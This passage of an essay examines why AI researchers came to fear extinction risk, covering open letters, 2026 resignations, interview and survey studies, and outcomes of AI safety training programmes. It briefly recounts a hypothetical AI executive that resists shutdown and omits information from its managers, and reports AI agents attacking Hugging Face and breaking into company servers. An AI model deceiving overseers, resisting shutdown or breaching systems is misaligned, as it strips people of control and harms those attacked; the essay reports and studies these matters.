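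Bengio may also give the arguments too little credit. A scientist might find it more comfortable to say that new data changed his mind than that a student had been right in 2015. He says it was painful to consider that his work might contribute to something very destructive, and he thinks people naturally look for reassuring reasons not to believe it. He may have changed his mind partly because the new systems made those reasons harder to accept. He thanks Krueger, among others, at the end of the essay.

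Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks, as Fast Company noted in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. Bengio summarises an argument Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge that May. Computers calculate exactly, so one copy of a model can pass what it has learned directly to another. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. An hour's conversation therefore conveys about 140,000 bits, which a gigabit network connection could transmit in about a seventh of a millisecond. Many copies of a model could learn from different data at once and share the results. Hinton argued that if engineers ever found the principles behind human intelligence, machines using them would automatically surpass us.

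This argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT, and Hinton or anyone else could have made it in 2015, when computers already had these advantages over people. It becomes urgent only if machines are close to learning the way people do, and progress in language models made that seem much more likely. Bengio's summary doesn't explain why Hinton became worried when he did, so Hinton's case is weaker evidence for the fright explanation than Bengio's own.

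Colleagues who had dismissed Russell as old-fashioned could hardly say the same about Hinton and Bengio, two founders of deep learning. Even if Hinton changed his mind because of a new AI system, he influenced others partly by persuading them as a respected insider.

### What a signature means

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, while Bengio was changing his mind. Its signatories called on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, and many readers took this as a sign that researchers now feared extinction.

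For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signatories to ask what they had meant, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he disagreed with "almost every line".

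Everyone who contributed thought AI development was moving too fast. They worried about false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, came closer to the safety community's argument. Engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but he thought that with this technology they might have only one chance to get something right.

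Struckman and Kupiec's study was a course project without peer review, and only about a quarter of those contacted took part. They wrote to extra people connected with MIT because they thought those emails were more likely to arrive. Even so, it is striking that so few of this group were worried about extinction, since the first people to sign a letter warning about loss of control ought to be more worried about it than most. ChatGPT and the race to compete with it seem to have alarmed many of them without convincing them of the safety community's main claim, so recruiters would have been mistaken to count them as converts.

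On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the statement that Krueger had initiated. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the worst dangers. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took these dangers seriously, so that each worried researcher would know that others were worried too, and that they knew she was. The statement could therefore make many more people speak up without changing anyone's private opinion.

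Who signed depended heavily on what they were committing to. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the pause letter, while the leaders of all the major companies signed the May statement, which called for no restrictions. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, and notes that LeCun had not signed. Altman and Amodei were hardly new to these concerns, since researchers linked to the safety community had helped found both their companies.

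Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the May statement and regretted it within days. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and overlooked the word "extinction". In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), he still considers catastrophic risk from AI and robotics worth worrying about, but he resolves not to sign group statements. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". This is stronger than anything the signatories had agreed to, because a person can want more attention paid to a danger without thinking it as likely or as serious as nuclear war.

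Krueger calls 2023 a "watershed moment", and it did change what prominent researchers were prepared to say. The same change is harder to find among ordinary researchers. ESPAI's October 2023 survey came after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both letters, so it can't separate their effects, but their combined effect was too small to move the median estimate of extinction risk. Researchers did expect high-level machine intelligence more than a decade sooner than they had in 2022. The new systems explain this shift better than the letters do, because a colleague's signature gives researchers little reason to expect machines to do every job sooner.

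The pause letter may also have put some people off. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he declined to sign the letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He believes the letter weakened the later statement, and that critics have used it for years to mock anyone who suggests advanced AI could be dangerous, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

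### After the letters

Public interest in the risk of extinction from AI faded even as AI systems improved enormously and advocates such as Nate Soares continued to warn about them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on and began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. The decline in interest suggests that better systems do not automatically frighten people, who may react to sudden surprises but grow used to steady improvement.

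Researchers' private opinions may not have followed the public conversation. ESPAI's median estimate of extinction risk doubled in December 2024, during this quieter period. The rise was largely a result of people answering in round numbers. Otherwise, it would be slightly better evidence that the systems influenced researchers than that publicity did.

In 2025 another group of researchers and public figures signed a statement opposing the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This was far more demanding than the statement company leaders had endorsed in 2023. It shows that some experts would now publicly support tough restrictions, but gives little evidence of when or why they came to that view.

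### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about preparing to slow AI development. The letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Fortune (2026), the attack seemed to have alarmed many people inside and outside the companies. Staff hoped that neutral, government-backed rules could bind all the companies at once and let each company check that the others complied.

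The timing suggests that the incident made many employees willing to sign, but people who knew the politics of open letters had also made the letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, observes that the letter was about preparing to intervene and did not demand immediate intervention. It used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the full danger. An employee could therefore sign without accepting any particular view of extinction. Since the employees had seen both the incident and the letter's wording, their signatures can't show which influenced them more.

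Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he had worked directly on making AI more capable. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him saying that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about their fears and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He said current models posed little risk, but he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, and said progress towards these was faster than Anthropic had expected.

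Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Coxon's post prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. The systems cannot have changed much in those few days, so these employees had probably been worried already and spoke because Coxon had gone first. The organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped for this kind of effect. Coxon said that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press.

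Most of the people in the news that month had been safety researchers for years. Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, had worked there on the safety of very powerful AI (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). But he had long considered superintelligent AI the most likely cause of his own death, so his view had changed mainly in how soon he expected the danger.

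Alex Turner also resigned from Google DeepMind, but over its contract with the Pentagon. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira says Turner wrote his doctorate on alignment and was once among the most popular writers on LessWrong. These three are weak evidence of whether mainstream researchers were changing their minds. Coxon may be better evidence, given his work, but his posts describe what frightened him about the companies more than how he first became frightened.

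Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by the posts but said some of the messaging could be publicity, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to pay for and build enough data centres. Executives who want to impress investors with their technology could plausibly have these motives. The motives are less plausible for Coxon, who accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, or for Hubinger, who admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

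The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports a different objection from the *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which argued that AI researchers have no special knowledge of what future machines will become. That is a fair warning against accepting their forecasts without question. It means that researchers frightened by a new model haven't necessarily learned anything about extinction, though it doesn't affect what caused their fear.

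Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats this as an implicit response to an Anthropic mathematician who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's chatbot. Nobody had yet verified the proof. If that interpretation is right, even an unverified claim about AI's abilities was enough to prompt a public warning from a rival company's executive.

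### Old arguments, new systems

Advocates and AI systems may have mattered in different ways. Advocates described the danger and kept making their arguments while most researchers ignored them. New systems then weakened the most common reason for ignoring those arguments, the belief that powerful AI was too far away to matter.

Krueger's path into the field fits this account. At university he heard that AI would be the most important event in history, and he later found the arguments about extinction online, but he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's lectures and learned that a neural network had won a major image-recognition contest. He was even more impressed by another network that wrote rambling text a letter at a time and made up plausible new words. His estimate fell from a century to a couple of decades in an afternoon.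 Bengio had a similar experience ten years later with a much better system.

Between Hubinger's two warnings, AI systems and his own standing changed much more than his argument did. According to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which draws on reporting by the *Washington Post*, he gave a talk in 2022 predicting that a sufficiently capable AI would kill us if it thought it could. He was three years out of university, worked at a little-known non-profit, and attracted little attention. In 2026 a similar warning from him drew tens of millions of views. By then AI agents had broken into companies' servers, and Hubinger had a senior job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies.

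The same article describes how a successful forecast can make advocates more credible. Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, hadn't taken seriously Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineers' work, but AI now writes his code. He credits the safety community with remarkable foresight about technology, but warns that being right about recent trends doesn't make the community's more speculative predictions true.

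Lambert's distinction helps explain ESPAI's results. A researcher who saw GPT-4 had a good reason to expect very capable machines sooner. But if she already thought such machines had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever they arrived, she had no reason to raise that figure just because they might arrive earlier. To raise it, she would also have to believe, as Bengio came to, that safety research couldn't catch up in the time left.

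Powerful systems don't frighten everyone who works on them. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. Both companies build some of the world's strongest models, so if he is right, the difference must come largely from the ideas staff share or from who chooses to work there. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that the more senior employees tended to be more concerned. They may know more about what the next models can do, but many of them also came from the safety community. LeCun remains unconvinced, though he has seen the same progress in language models as Hinton and Bengio and heard the same arguments.

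It is hard to know how this history would have gone without advocates. People who worried about AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, and alignment researchers helped develop the training behind modern chatbots. The systems that frightened Bengio therefore came partly from the community whose arguments he had resisted. Without that community, other companies might have built similar systems later, and researchers might have studied them without considering extinction.

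Nobody has collected the data that would separate these causes for ordinary researchers. An annual survey of the same people would help if it recorded their opinions, the arguments they had heard, and the systems they had used. Without such data, the combined account is the best explanation of what happened to Bengio and Krueger, but only a reasonable guess about everyone else.

If that guess is right, the immediate results of outreach can be misleading. A month after the 2015 email discussion, Krueger would have seemed to have achieved very little, but eight years later Bengio was among the most prominent scientists warning about extinction. Still, recruiters can't assume that every sceptic will follow the same path, and they can't control whether something as surprising as ChatGPT comes out after they talk to one.

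## Can researchers be persuaded one at a time?

Some machine-learning researchers say a conversation changed what they think about advanced AI, but these conversations seldom change what they work on. Nobody has tested conversations against a control group, so we don't know how many of the reported changes would have happened anyway. The one randomised experiment tested short readings instead and found no clear effect.

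### Who agreed to talk, and what they heard

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and later the founder of Humans in Control, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The other five were recommended.

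The researchers who were emailed had been chosen at random, but Gates recalls that fewer than 5% of them responded, even though the interviews were paid. The invitation included questions about AI's benefits and risks and what respondents wished their colleagues believed, but it didn't mention AI safety, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. Gates thought the people who accepted were mostly sociable, had time to spare, and wanted to help or wanted the money. They were also fairly junior, with a median age of about 30. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and only three were full professors.

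Gates first asked whether AI would ever have the mental abilities to do every human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. At some point in the conversation, 75% said it would. Gates then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive.

The alignment argument starts from how hard it is to express human wishes in mathematics. For example, someone might tell an AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. If engineers can't write down exactly what that means, a very intelligent system will pursue something slightly different, which could be dangerous.

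According to the argument about instrumental incentives, this AI has the same reason as the paperclip machine to resist being switched off. It needs approval from its human managers, who want a one-page memo, so it leaves out the information that might make them refuse.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument about incentives called that one valid. This way of counting by Gates's team was generous, since 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument also objected to it at another point. One person classified most of the responses, and nobody systematically checked the classifications.

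About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Some who objected to the alignment argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch it in testing. Others said that people's goals often conflict too, and society copes. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI.

Among computer vision researchers, 57% never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 30% of reinforcement learning researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers train programs by rewarding them, so they may have seen badly chosen rewards go wrong. Each group had only about 19 people. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, but the analysis tested many relationships without correcting for those that would appear by chance.

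### From agreeing to acting

In late July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees three yes-or-no questions. The email included a request for permission to publish their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

A 95% reply rate is excellent for a follow-up survey, but a "yes" doesn't show what new action the person took or which way their beliefs moved. About 60% of the people who hadn't accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. Some in the first group may have become more worried later, while others may just have understood better why they disagreed.

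Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. To avoid annoying people, Gates tended to skip the question with those who rejected the arguments or thought very general AI would never exist. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

Those who declined usually said it wasn't their problem, because they had other priorities or the wrong skills or job for it. Some wanted to see the danger in current systems first, and some thought they were too far from the leading research to contribute. Gates also met many researchers who assumed that companies, governments or society had the matter under control.

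Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether people wanted to work on the problem. Among those who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument and 31% of those who rejected it were interested in such work or already doing it. Having heard of AI safety was a better predictor. Of those asked, 37% of people who had heard of it were interested or already involved, compared with 10% of those who hadn't.

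Interest was also higher among people who expected advanced AI soon. Of the 21 people who firmly thought it would never arrive, only about five answered the question, and none of them was interested. Gates suspects that many interviewees took the question to be about whether they personally had room for an alignment project close to their existing research. A doctoral student funded by her supervisor's grant, for example, could accept the whole argument and still have to say no.

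An expression of interest didn't predict action either. None of the 13 potentially interested people later reported doing anything new at work, and all 12 people who did had either turned down alignment work or given no answer about it. These numbers are very small. If each of the 11 potentially interested people who answered the follow-up had the average 15% chance of acting, there would still be about a one in six chance that none of them would. Even so, a recruiter shouldn't read much into polite interest.

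Asking people whether they have changed their minds seems more useful. Of the 58 interviewees who answered, 24 said yes, and they were considerably more likely than those who said no to report a lasting effect months later. Nobody who said no later reported a new action. Gates mostly avoided asking people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share of all interviewees who changed their minds is probably lower than 24 out of 58.

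Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had noticed the same gap between agreement and action when he was a doctoral student in Germany. He talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, in private chats, at invited talks, and beside a conference poster that invited questions. Most were more open to the subject than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. But even people who agreed that the problem was very serious and knew they could help rarely changed what they did.

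Many of these academics preferred to make their existing research sound like AI safety. Hobbhahn admits he once did this himself and thinks it is understandable given the pressure to publish. The professors he met were the quickest to dismiss the problem, though he had spoken to only a handful. He saw several possible explanations, including their investment in their own fields and their memories of earlier AI hype.

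Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert people. Instead, he explained why some researchers worried about AI, then suggested projects near the listener's own field. For example, he would point someone working on reinforcement learning towards reward design. He says he knows of people who entered AI safety because of these conversations, but he doesn't say how many. His evidence is also mostly what people told a friendly colleague in person, and they may have overstated their agreement to be polite.

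He came to think that agreement was valuable even when nobody changed jobs. Academics review papers, teach students and help decide who gets funding, so a professor who merely considers safety a respectable topic can greatly help a student who wants to work on it. Studies that count only career changes would miss this benefit.

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that tried to help people act on their agreement. Its staff discussed catastrophic risk with experienced ML professionals, then agreed on goals with each person and offered suitable introductions and opportunities. Arkose reports that it held one-on-one calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and that 78% of them said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

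That is much higher than the 15% who reported a new action after Gates's interviews, but the two figures measure different things. Gates's invitation did not mention safety, whereas about a third of Arkose's calls came from referrals, often by people already interested in safety. "Accelerated" could also mean anything from reading a paper sooner to changing jobs. When Arkose announced in 2025 that it was closing for lack of money, a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or published research among the people it had called. Funders might have found such records more persuasive than a survey. Arkose had said that May that several funders considered it just short of their standard for funding.

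### Texts that researchers like

Gates and Collin Burns also ran a pilot study of written and recorded introductions to AI safety. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they asked 28 randomly selected authors from leading ML conferences to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

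The opening posts of *More Is Different for AI*, by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first. A talk by Gates about the interviews was second, and Sam Bowman's essay to his colleagues in natural language processing was third. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment were fourth, and Stuart Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* was fifth. Pieces by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked lowest, although effective altruists tend to like all three.

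The researchers wanted to hear from people who worked on AI and to see empirical evidence. They complained about philosophical arguments, speculation, and too much emphasis on fear or extinction. Hobbhahn got similar reactions from academics. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a model is doing. These academics also tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even one without peer review.

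But researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. One reader of the pilot pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so sceptics have little to reject. The reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish them and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real research field. An article that had nothing to do with AI risk could in principle have won. Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each piece had changed anyone's mind. Commenters also disagreed about whether it was honest to choose arguments for their appeal.

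The authors' reputations probably affected the ratings too. Another commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that a famous ML researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be the money or the access to researchers to run such a study. With only 28 people, small differences in the ranking mean very little.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. Severin Field had AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very powerful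 AI arriving soon. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no passage clearly moved people more than the *WIRED* article did. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. Field's result is decent evidence that one good essay won't transform most researchers' opinions, but we can infer very little from it about the effect of an hour's conversation.

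### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Field's main finding was that the people who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, which underlies Gates's argument about incentives. 21% said they knew it at least fairly well, while 63% said they had never heard of it or knew little more than the name.

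Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field thinks some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and that communication should therefore start with the basic concepts.

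This may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that teaching people the concepts would worry them. People who are already worried have more reason to look up concepts like scalable oversight. Something else, such as having friends in the safety community, could also lead to both the knowledge and the worry.

The survey also included safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their jobs. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field did the research. Even a group that small can create a correlation between knowing the concepts and being worried. Suppose a survey includes 10 safety researchers, who all know the concepts and are all worried, and 90 other researchers. Of those 90, 20 know the concepts and 70 don't, and 30% of each group are worried. Then 16 of the 30 people who know the concepts are worried (53%), compared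 with 21 of the 70 who don't (30%). Familiarity seems to go with much more worry, although in this example learning the concepts has no effect on anyone.

The survey at the Harvard event in March 2026 gave a different result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates of the risk as people who knew little. At the event, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

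Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven broad ranges, so a small change in opinion could move the median a long way. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it, and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are far too few to show how experts respond in general, but this would make sense if the experts had already heard most of what Soares had to say.

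The Harvard results are weak evidence of how ML researchers would respond. The audience was self-selected, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject, while 13 were retired. The survey didn't ask who worked on machine learning. An ML researcher who raises her estimate of the risk may have to reconsider her job, which a retired person doesn't have to do.

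The study also measured opinions immediately after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people completed the first survey but couldn't be matched to a second one, and they may have been less impressed than those who completed both. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves and acknowledge most of these problems. They didn't contact the audience again, so we can't tell whether anyone's estimate stayed higher for even a week.

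### What 100 interviews might produce

Suppose a safety organisation wants to interview 100 ML researchers using Gates's approach. If 5% of the people it contacts agree to talk, it will have to email 2,000. At 50 minutes each, the interviews will take about 83 hours, not counting the time spent finding people and arranging calls. If everyone answers a follow-up six months later and responds as Gates's interviewees did, 51 will report a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 will report taking a new action at work.

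Even if the new interviewees were very similar to Gates's, the second number could easily be different, because 12 people out of 82 is a small basis for a forecast. The usual margin of error runs from about 9% to 24%.

The organisation then has to find out what those 15 people did. Gates's question let each researcher decide what counted as a new action, and people who were paid for a pleasant conversation may answer generously. Suppose the organisation finds that five of them only mentioned the subject to a colleague or saved some papers to read, while ten made a substantial change by starting a project, changing a course they taught or applying for a job.

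Some of those ten might have made the same change without an interview. To estimate how many, the organisation could find 200 researchers willing to talk, interview a random 100 straight away, and make the others wait a year. If four people on the waiting list make a similar change in the first six months, the interviews have produced about six changes instead of 15. If nine do, the interviews have produced about one. The figures of five, four and nine are invented, because nobody has run this experiment. But AI was in the news often enough in 2022 that some of Gates's interviewees could well have become interested on their own.

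The 51 reports of lasting effects are harder to correct, because people on a waiting list can't say whether an interview affected them. The organisation would have to ask everyone the same questions about AI at the start and again six months later, then compare how much views had changed in the interviewed and waiting-list groups. It should also record the direction of each change. If 30 people became more worried and 21 became more confident in their objections, all 51 could truthfully report a lasting effect, but the net shift towards concern would be only nine people.

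Checks like these could also reveal benefits that Gates's follow-up missed. Six months is a short time in research, and a doctoral student may have to finish her current project before starting another. A change of mind can take years, as Bengio's did. People also forget where they first heard an idea, so a researcher who moves into safety in 2030 may not remember a conversation from 2026.

Even six real changes might be worth the effort, since the organisation would have spent about 14 hours of conversation on each. That time would be very well spent if one of the six became an excellent alignment researcher, but not if most of them took jobs training larger models.

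## What recruits do after they join

Most people who finish an AI safety training programme appear to go on to work in safety. Estimates of the share who end up making AI more capable range from about 1% to 11%. But nearly all these figures come from the programmes themselves, and they mostly describe people who already wanted to work on safety when they applied. They are much weaker evidence of what a mainstream ML researcher would do after a conversation or workshop persuaded her.

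### How big the field is

An analyst estimated in 2025 that known safety organisations employed about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, up from about 300, and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, up from about 100. The analyst found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people each one employed.

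Because this method counts people at safety organisations rather than everyone who works on safety, it misses university researchers who do safety work under another name. One reader noticed that the list also left out several Chinese groups. The same reader, a member of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, said the centre had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. Other errors inflate the total. The list includes Apart Research twice, and it counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, although a member of that centre thought perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned very advanced AI.

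In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, said that "something like two to three thousand people" worked full time on making AI go well. That description is looser than the analyst's, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their figures is growth.

The number of trainees seems to be growing faster than the number of jobs. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that the field would train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than three times the entire technical staff in the 2025 count. Unless the count was far too low, many of these fellows won't find a safety job soon, and some will have learned skills that AI companies pay well for.

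### Who gets into the programmes

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches ML engineering for safety research, had 571 applicants that year, and 27 people started. Both programmes turned away about 95% of applicants.

ARENA reports that 12 of the 26 people who finished held or were studying for doctorates, in fields as different as epidemiology and particle physics. Only four had spent more than a year as professional software engineers, and eight already had safety work or a safety fellowship. On arrival, they rated their knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 and of reinforcement learning at 3.0. Few of them could have been the experienced ML researchers Hendrycks wanted to recruit. ARENA also advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety, and one of its two main selection criteria is how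 likely an applicant is to work on safety rather than general AI development.

MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no ML experience, but its 2026 scoring favoured people whose background was close to existing projects. For its experimental research track, MATS gave research skills half the weight, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It then multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied to. With perfect marks, such an applicant would score 8 out of 10, the same as someone from a closely related field who got 8 for everything. Mathematical ability counted for 7% of the total. Wentworth, who wants to recruit physicists for the hardest problems, would probably think this process selects more Bobs.

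### Where the graduates go

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course took 342 people at a cost of roughly £440 each. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of them worked on safety when BlueDot accepted them. BlueDot later looked everyone up online and surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123 of them, or 36%, were working on safety.

BlueDot says that 85 of the 105 new safety workers already wanted safety careers, and that the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would otherwise be doing something else. On that basis, the course cost about £1,400 for each new safety worker, or about £7,500 for each one who wouldn't have joined anyway. Either cost would be very low. But many people became interested in AI during those two years, so more of the 20 might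 have joined without the course than BlueDot believes, and it had no comparison group to check this. It could have looked up what happened to the 108 applicants it turned down, although they were probably weaker candidates to begin with.

80,000 Hours makes a larger claim, that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time safety jobs. This claim needs more caution, because those people would make up between a third and a half of the field by Erwan's estimate of its size. That is possible for an organisation that teaches so many beginners, but BlueDot may also be using a generous definition of a safety job.

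MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing in 2024, and 72 (46%) answered. Of those, 49% worked on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. MATS later disclosed that three alumni had described their work as capabilities, but two had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them raises the share to about 4%.

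Those three answers also show that such jobs are hard to classify. Two of the alumni worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the work that Coxon later resigned from, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third helped start-ups that were meant to improve safety. More than half of the alumni didn't answer the survey, and someone who had left safety for a better-paid job might well ignore one from a safety programme. A person at MATS has since said that its longer-term career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which would put 11% of those two groups in capabilities.

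The best independent check is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships. Clay found that about 80% still worked in AI safety, close to the figure MATS gives for its own alumni. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. He produced these figures quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of safety work. He also found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he calls the results directional.

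Clay's 4.5% could overstate the share of fellows who go into capabilities research, because some of the 30 may do policy or security work. It could also be too low, because his sample includes people from a journalism fellowship and three fellowships that mostly cover policy, who are unlikely to train large models. If none of the 30 came from those four programmes, the share among the rest would be about 7%.

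Even a correct count of participants' jobs after a course can give the programme too much credit, because it doesn't show whether the course led to those jobs. ARENA reports that when its 2026 course ended, six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of taking part.

### What employers can't find

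Andy Jones wrote in 2021 that AI safety needed great engineers. By late 2025, employers mostly complained about a lack of senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many talented juniors were arriving but few people could supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only those who needed little help. They gave far more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they knew than to a degree, an interview or even a publication, which makes it harder for outsiders to get in.

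Good engineers are still valuable, but a short course may not produce the kind that companies want. Adding a safety method to a commercial model means improving one behaviour without making the product worse at coding or following instructions. Companies tend to give this work to engineers they already employ. Interviewees also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools, because juniors often accepted bad code without noticing. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

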